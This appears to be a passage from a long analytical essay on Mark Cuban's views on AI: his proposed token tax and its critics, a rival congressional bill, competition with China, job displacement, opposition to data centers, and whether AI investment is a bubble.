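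Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Windows at Microsoft, objected to the token tax with the line "Imagine a bit tax in 1995". If Congress had charged one cent per million bits sent over the internet, the tax would have seemed tiny at the time, but streaming a five-gigabyte film would now cost $400 in tax. The comparison is especially awkward for Cuban because he made his fortune from streaming.

A percentage rate would fix much of this. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for studying token taxes and would charge a percentage of what the customer pays. At 10%, the tax on $1 of tokens would be 10 cents whether the model was cheap or expensive, and the tax per token would fall along with prices. They would also exempt companies below some level of revenue and tax only final use, so a business buying AI to make something else wouldn't pay. Taxing only final use avoids taxing the same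 work at every stage of production. But a company that replaced its clerks with AI might then pay nothing, and Cuban's tax would lose much of its revenue.

### Efficiency

According to Cryptonewz's *Cuban* (2026), Cuban wants the tax to make developers optimize tokenization (how software cuts text into tokens) and use much less energy. A tax on tokens is a poor way to save energy. A large model can use many times more electricity per token than a small one, but the tax would be the same 50 cents for both. A company that halved its electricity use per token would owe just as much tax, but it could halve its tax by making each token twice as long, even if this saved little energy.

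Irwin and colleagues count this as an advantage. In their example, a company halves the computing it needs to write 1,000 tokens. A tax on computation would fall by half, while a token tax would stay the same. They prefer the token tax because the tokens still replace the same amount of human work. That makes sense if the goal is to tax automation, but Cuban says he wants to reward efficiency. A tax on data centers' electricity would do so more directly. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists one as an option, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed starting with a tax on data centers' energy use.

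Cuban thinks the tax would push AI companies to find savings larger than the tax itself. Critics on X told him that the market already rewards efficiency. AI companies already have a strong reason to look for such savings, because computing is one of their biggest costs. The tax would mostly give them a new reason to produce fewer tokens, for example by making answers shorter or having the model reason less before answering. That would cut some waste but also make some answers worse.

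### Foreign models and private machines

Palmer Luckey, who founded the defense company Anduril, objected that the tax would push customers toward foreign models and give the federal government a new way to track how people use AI. Friedman agreed about foreign models, because an American company could avoid the tax by buying from a provider abroad.

Irwin and colleagues would partly solve the problem of taxing foreign providers by collecting the tax where people use the tokens, wherever the model runs. A Chinese company selling to a customer in Ohio would then owe the same rate as OpenAI. Collecting from a small provider with no American office would be hard, but large American companies want to obey the law and could pay the tax themselves.

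How hard it is to track tokens depends on how many loopholes the government will tolerate. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, so they could report a total without revealing what anyone wrote, but checking that total is harder. Irwin and colleagues point out that companies could underreport, especially the hidden tokens a model writes while it reasons. They want cloud companies to keep independent records, but they concede that nobody can yet verify the counts reliably without access to the model's internals.

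Use on private machines is even harder to tax, because a company can download an open model and run it on its own chips without telling anyone. To detect this, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that reports how its owner uses it. Such monitoring is close to what Luckey fears. Cuban's exemptions make it unnecessary, but they would let large companies escape the tax by running open models themselves, which small companies often can't afford to do.

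### The comparison with crypto

Cuban's main reply to his critics was that this debate was "no different" from the one over cryptocurrency. "This is exactly what EVERYONE said about crypto," he wrote on May 18. "Any regulation is bad." He said that people had "crucified" him for arguing that crypto needed regulation to reach ordinary customers, and that every major crypto company now gives money to political committees to get more legislation passed.

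Crypto companies wanted to know which agency would oversee them and how the government would tax their customers, because the uncertainty kept people away. A token tax, by contrast, wouldn't settle any legal question that is holding AI back. ChatGPT reached ordinary people without one, and the tax would just raise costs. Crypto is also a strange model for Cuban, given his fear of regulatory capture, because the industry spends heavily to shape its own rules.

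A better argument for Cuban is that some people in the industry already accept the idea of a tax. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI models, though he said it was not in his economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10% on the tokens it uses (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

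### Whether AI needs its own tax

In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) object to any special tax on tokens or computing. Both work for the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors simple taxes with low rates. They argue that such a tax penalizes people for adopting new technology, and that the government can collect revenue from AI through existing taxes. For instance, investors will owe tax on gains when they sell shares, and Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered residents' tax burden in 2025 partly because its data centers paid so much property tax.

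Ramzanali is less confident in the existing taxes. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, more than seven times what Cuban's tax would raise in its first year. Anyone who mainly wants tax revenue from the AI boom might do better to start by cutting those breaks, although some only postpone tax.

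The case for a special tax is stronger if AI replaces a lot of workers, because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a tax on computing a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht agrees in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that it would slow automation, but considers that a good reason to reject it. Cuban doesn't fit well on either side, since he proposes a tax on tokens but wants companies to use far more AI.

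### A rival bill in Congress

On August 6, 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats introduced a bill that avoids some of the flaws in Cuban's plan. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would tax large AI companies and spend the money on public jobs. While unemployment is 5% or less, a company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise with unemployment. Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that the bill uses both measures so that companies can't avoid the tax by changing what counts as a token.

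The table assumes a company sells a trillion tokens in a year. It uses the late-2025 prices above and Cuban's maximum rate, and it ignores his exemption for open models and Casar's for smaller companies.

| Price per million tokens | Sales | Cuban's tax | Casar's tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25 | $25 million | $500,000 (2%) | $750,000 (3%) |
| 42 cents | $420,000 | $500,000 (119%) | $12,600 (3%) |

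Casar's version is in effect a revenue tax with a token tax as a backup. If the value of a token means its normal selling price, the 2% token tax applies only when a company's revenue is less than two-thirds of the value of its tokens, for example because it gives many of them away.

The bill also treats open models differently, in that the company that deploys one would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. This closes Cuban's loophole on paper, but officials would have to work out why a company employs fewer people than it might have. Bunn and Muresiano describe the same difficulty in a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, which few eligible people use, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff.

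### The tax and the race with China

Cuban warned in 2024 that regulating AI would help China take the lead. A tax is milder than a licensing system because it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, and adding 2% to the price of an expensive model wouldn't determine which country leads. His exemption for open models is harder to defend because the best ones are Chinese. A tax that spares them and doubles the price of cheap American closed models would send customers to Chinese developers.

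He has been relaxed about China before when a tax was involved. In August 2025 he praised Trump's deal to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for a share of the sales. SAN's *‘ULTIMATE wealth tax’* reports that he called it a "sales tax on two of the biggest semi companies in the country" and a "brilliant move". That tax at least fell on sales to China, but the chips helped Chinese companies build AI. His support for the deal is hard to reconcile with his claim that losing the race would mean losing everything.

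The token tax would fit Cuban's views on China better if it were a percentage of all AI sales to American customers, including sales of open models that companies host for them. But American startups that build on open models, which he wanted to protect from regulation, would then pay too unless they were small enough to be exempt.

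## Jobs, public anger and the investment boom

Cuban expects AI to change nearly every company, but he doesn't expect it to put most office workers out of a job. Besides his sippy-cup argument, he has given practical reasons, such as what AI agents cost and how hard they are to set up.

### Why he doubts mass replacement

In February 2026 Cuban called cost the "smartest counter" he had seen to forecasts of mass job losses. Jason Calacanis and Chamath Palihapitiya, two hosts of the All-In podcast, had said that AI agents cost more than $300 a day in some cases, which Fore puts at over $100,000 a year. An office worker who costs an employer $75,000 a year costs about $300 per working day. At that price an agent has to do at least a whole job to save money, and somebody still has to check its work.

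Cost is probably a temporary obstacle. If the price of the same work halves every year, the $300 agent will cost less than $40 a day after three years. In July, Calacanis told Cuban in All-In's *Mark Cuban on the AI Bubble* (2026) that his own employees could each spend a couple of thousand dollars a month on AI, and that he only cared about the gains. Two or three of them were building software that he thought would once have cost $2 million or $3 million a year from an outside company. "You just would not have done it," Cuban replied. This example is a better argument against mass replacement than the price of agents, because the AI did work that the firm had never paid anyone to do.

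Cuban's next reason was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft send engineers to their customers to get AI working. He said Microsoft was hiring 6,000 people for this. If AI were as capable as people say, he argued, a company could just ask it to do a job and to explain how to set it up.

This is good evidence that adoption will be slow, but not that it will stop short of replacing people. If each of the 6,000 engineers spends a year setting up a system that does the work of 20 clerks, they will have automated 120,000 jobs.

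He also gave an example of a simple task that he said chatbots fail at. If you ask Claude or ChatGPT to look up Calacanis's investments and email you a report every week, he said, "you can't do it" without knowing how to program. But in March he had said that Claude took 12 minutes to build him a weekly report on drug prices. The main difference seems to be the email, and ChatGPT had let paying subscribers schedule recurring tasks since January 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI gave people who pay $20 a month an agent that can browse the web and repeat a finished task every week. Because a company can add a missing feature like this within months, its absence is a poor basis for a forecast about millions of jobs.

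### What Amodei actually forecast

Cuban told Calacanis that Dario Amodei "and everybody" had said 50% of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within two years. Two years later, he said, employment was still growing.

Amodei's forecast was narrower than Cuban's version of it and had a later deadline. According to *Everyone agrees that you hate AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all *entry-level* office jobs within five years and that unemployment could reach 20%. Fore gives Amodei's range as one to five years. If one white-collar job in five is entry-level, Amodei's forecast covered 10% of white-collar jobs, and Cuban's version is five times as large. Amodei made the forecast in May 2025, so only 14 months had passed when Cuban declared it wrong. It could still prove badly wrong, but nobody can know that until 2030.

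In March Cuban had told Kantrowitz that Amodei was trying to scare everybody because "that's part of raising money". He compared this to his own claim, in the Broadcast.com days, that streaming would soon replace cable and satellite. According to Dallas Innovates, he admitted that it didn't, but said that 30 years later "we've kind of gotten there". Amodei's motive is a reason to doubt his dates, but Cuban's comparison suggests that a forecast that helps raise money can still turn out roughly right.

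### Who he thinks will win

Cuban's forecast for companies is much more drastic than his forecast for workers. In March he predicted that companies would be great at AI or gone within three years. He argued that a company can't get much out of AI by adding it to the way it already works. It has to rebuild itself, and a chief executive who tries this may see the stock price collapse along the way. Cuban expects software companies to survive if they own information that AI models can't get elsewhere. He gave the example of DocuSign, which has information on how the rules for signing documents differ from place to place.

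Cuban's prediction that companies that are bad at AI will fail within three years is hard to reconcile with his reassurance about jobs. In July he said that chief executives "have no clue what is going on" with AI and that this would not change. He can't mean both claims literally, because then most companies would fail by 2029 and their workers would lose their jobs. Many companies also survive for decades with outdated technology because they have loyal customers, a good location or little competition.

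Cuban told Kantrowitz that some people would lose their jobs, "no question about it", mainly those who reformat documents or answer yes-or-no questions. He also said that entry-level programming jobs at big companies are "just not going to be there".

He therefore advises graduates to go to small and medium-sized businesses, which don't have big IT departments. In Masters of Scale he suggests that graduates offer to find the tasks everybody hates and build agents to do them. He thinks they could charge $100 an hour and keep getting work, because an agent may stop working properly when the model it runs on changes.

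This is sensible advice for an individual, but it is unclear how many graduates could follow it. A graduate who wants to earn $100,000 a year this way has to bill 1,000 hours, and Cuban describes jobs that last "a few hours, a few weeks". That takes many customers, and many new graduates don't know how to find them. His own investments may shrink the market too. He said in July that people make 770,000 applications a week with Lovable and that only 20% of its users are engineers. A shop owner who can build a tool by describing it has less need to hire a graduate who took one programming class.

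More recently, Cuban has described AI as a source of competition between workers. In October, he warned that people could lose out to colleagues who use AI better, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says AI Won't Take Your Job* (2026). Burleigh's *Billionaire Mark Cuban warns workers who push back on AI* (2026) reports his prediction that people who resist AI will be "stuck at the office" while their peers enjoy more free time.

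It makes little difference to someone who loses a job whether AI replaced them or a colleague using AI did. Suppose ten people do all the work in an office and AI doubles what each can do. The office then needs seven or eight people if customers want 50% more work, and 15 if they want three times as much. So the number of jobs depends on whether demand grows faster than output per worker, and learning to use AI mostly affects who gets them. The free time isn't guaranteed either, since an employer may give more work to someone who finishes early.

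### The evidence on employment

In early 2026, the evidence mostly supported Cuban. Fore quotes Oxford Economics analysts who said companies didn't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. Sam Altman said some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

The share of American job cuts that companies blamed mainly on AI then rose from 7% in January to nearly 40% in May, according to figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, cited in the Star-Telegram's *Mark Cuban has strong words on AI companies and job losses*. This is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, because a company would rather tell investors that it is adopting AI than that it hired too many people.

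In August 2025 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.

AI is unlikely to explain all of this. The decline began around the time ChatGPT came out, when few companies were using it seriously and interest rates were rising fast. The researchers controlled for anything that affected all of a company's workers equally, but hiring cuts usually hurt young people most.

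In late 2025 Cuban told el Kaliouby that unemployment among recent college graduates was 9.2%, which he called "scary". That figure covers all recent graduates, so it can't show whether AI was the cause.

Cuban's doubts about AI replacing workers en masse have held up so far. But if AI is part of the reason young workers are struggling, most of the harm falls on people seeking their first office job, and layoff counts leave out people who were never hired. Cuban's remark about entry-level programmers fits that possibility better than his claim that "people are hiring".

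### The fight over data centers

On June 25, 2026, Cuban wrote on X that the fight against data centers "has nothing to do with data centers". He called them "a proxy for the hate towards AI" and the wealth it was concentrating. The Star-Telegram cites a count of at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. In a May Gallup survey, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data center near their community.

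"Nothing" is an exaggeration, because residents complained about power use, water, noise and utility bills, which people can object to without having an opinion about AI. But anger at AI may help explain why so many towns are fighting at once.

Cuban said the big AI companies "all suck at putting people first" and should stop buying politicians and hiring celebrities. He wanted them to visit the towns and cities that AI will disrupt, ask what people need and pay for it. He told them to do the same for working artists and creative unions, and to skip the studios. He expected this to cost billions of dollars, which he called "a cost of doing business", and warned that the companies would never get the data centers they need without it.

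This could work as a way to get data centers built. The 75 projects cost about $1.7 billion each on average, so a company that gave 2% of that to the host town would pay about $35 million, which is a lot of money for a small town. Residents might still reasonably suspect a bribe, especially if their electricity bills keep rising.

The plan would do much less for people who lose their jobs. Lichtenberg reports Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs's estimate that AI could displace up to 15 million American workers over about a decade, though Briggs expects new jobs to replace the old ones. If AI companies spent $5 billion a year for ten years and all of it went to those workers, each would get about $3,300. Many of them would live in cities far from any data center, so money meant to win over host towns would not reach them.

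### Krugman, Kedrosky and the source of the anger

On the same day as Cuban's post, the economist Paul Krugman blamed the AI industry for the anger. According to Lichtenberg's summary, Krugman argued that AI executives predicted devastation to impress investors and frighten businesses into buying, and realized too late that the public was listening too. Cuban had said something similar about Amodei in March. Krugman added that employers and software companies force people to use AI.

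Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT fellow, asked why Americans dislike AI more than people in almost any other country. He cited a survey of 24,000 adults in 30 countries and argued that the pessimism doesn't follow education, politics or media habits. He thinks it comes from what happens to Americans who lose their jobs. A Norwegian gets about 67% of previous wages while looking for work, and a German gets 60%. An American often loses the family's health coverage along with the paycheck.

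Under Norway's rules, someone who earned $60,000 a year and was out of work for six months would get about $20,000. That is six times the payment in the example above, so even generous AI companies couldn't replace unemployment insurance.

Kedrosky's safety-net explanation has a weakness. Some of the 30 countries surveyed almost certainly do even less for the unemployed than the United States does, yet people in nearly all of the countries like AI more than Americans do. Perhaps losing a job matters most to people who already have a comfortable one, but then the safety net is only part of the explanation.

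In September, Cuban blamed social media algorithms for amplifying hostility to AI. If Kedrosky is right that media habits don't matter much, those posts were a step backward from June, when Cuban told AI companies to earn people's trust by helping them. His two explanations are compatible, since an algorithm can spread a justified complaint, but giving money to a town doesn't change the algorithm. His June advice is more useful because it addresses something the companies control.

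### From "no" to "we're in a bubble"

Cuban has become gloomier about AI investment over the past year. In late 2025 el Kaliouby asked him whether AI was in a bubble. He said no, because in 1999 people in taxis had talked about nothing but stocks, and he didn't see that in 2025. He did worry that the labs were overspending in case one of them took the whole market, as Google did in search.

By March 2026 Cuban was harsher. Kantrowitz asked what return OpenAI would need on its plan to spend more than $1 trillion on infrastructure. "They'll never get it," Cuban said, according to StationLM's transcript. He thought the spending might work if there were three or four winners, but that with more, a lab would have spent a trillion dollars to be one app among many.

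On October 26, Cuban told Steven Bartlett, host of *The Diary of a CEO*, that "we're in a bubble". IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says 'We're in a Bubble'* (2026) lists his concerns as speculative trading, corporate debt and the chance that more efficient AI will leave data centers underused.

The efficiency argument draws on the 1990s, when telecom companies laid huge amounts of fiber-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to soar. It did, but engineers also learned to send far more data through each strand. Much of the cable stayed "dark", or unused, and Calacanis recalled that buyers got it for pennies on the dollar. Cuban expects the same to happen with AI and thinks many data centers will end up as pickleball courts.

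Whether he is right depends on whether demand or efficiency grows faster. Suppose that over ten years engineers get 50 times as much AI work out of each unit of electricity. The industry would then need a fifth of today's power if demand grew 10-fold, and ten times today's power if it grew 500-fold. When Cuban proposed his token tax, he expected the revenue to grow 30- to 100-fold over a decade. If token use grew that much, the industry would need between 60% and 200% of today's power, so its power use could fall or rise even under his own forecast.

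Idle data centers would be worse for investors than idle fiber was. Fiber can stay in the ground for decades until somebody needs it, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. The buildings and their power connections would last longer and could be used for newer chips.

### Video and the need for growth

Cuban told Calacanis that if his forecast about data centers fails, "it's going to be because of video". Video needs far more computing than text. Google's Gemini turns an hour of video into roughly a million tokens, while a transcript of an hour of talk takes about 12,000.

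This exception undermines his forecast, because he also says that in ten years nothing in AI will be text and pictures, and he has invested in world models on that basis. If he is right about video, demand for computing should be enormous. Both predictions could still hold if world models need much less computing than today's video systems, but he doesn't argue that.

The glut Cuban predicts doesn't seem to have arrived yet. Anthropic limits how much even paying customers can use Claude, which it would have less reason to do if it had computing power to spare.

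Spending on this scale still pays off only if sales keep growing fast, which is what Cuban means when he says that the industry is "planning for perfection". A lab with revenue of $70 billion a year that has promised to spend $900 billion, for example, would need about 13 years to take in that much at its current pace. If its revenue doubled every year, it would take in $980 billion over the next three years. Even then, as Calacanis pointed out, investors need the money to come back as profit, not just revenue.

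### Who would get hurt

In October Cuban said that hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies that build data centers, were "borrowing more than they're making". That was not true in 2025. *Who Pays for the AI Bubble?* (Xaman, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $121 billion in bonds that year. Together they made more than $300 billion in profit. But their finances are getting tighter. Xaman reports that Meta invested $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $2 billion more than its business brought in.

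Cuban's complaint that Nvidia is "subsidizing half the industry" is stronger. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Mark Cuban Warns Hyperscaler Borrowing Could Create A "Debt Bubble"* that Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs and is helping to raise over $500 billion more from other investors. It has also promised to cover up to $108.5 billion if others can't pay. Much of this money comes back to Nvidia when the labs and their data centers buy its chips. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time.

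Cuban has changed his mind about who would suffer in a crash. In July he said a crash could destroy venture capital and private equity funds but wouldn't affect most Americans, because the riskiest companies weren't on the stock market. In October he warned that the whole country could get into a "debt bubble", because the government and the technology companies are borrowing heavily at the same time. The October view is more plausible, since millions of people own Nvidia, Meta and Alphabet through their retirement funds.

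In July he also advised employees of the AI labs to protect themselves with a collar, which limits both losses and gains. Someone with a $100 share might buy the right to sell it at $90 and pay for that by selling the right to buy it at $130. Cuban did this with his Yahoo stock after the sale of Broadcast.com. Before he could set up the collar, he had Goldman Sachs build an index of internet stocks he thought were terrible, and he bet against them. He was right about the bubble, but the stocks kept rising and he lost tens of millions of dollars, which he says he later made back. He hasn't said when he expects the AI bubble to burst.
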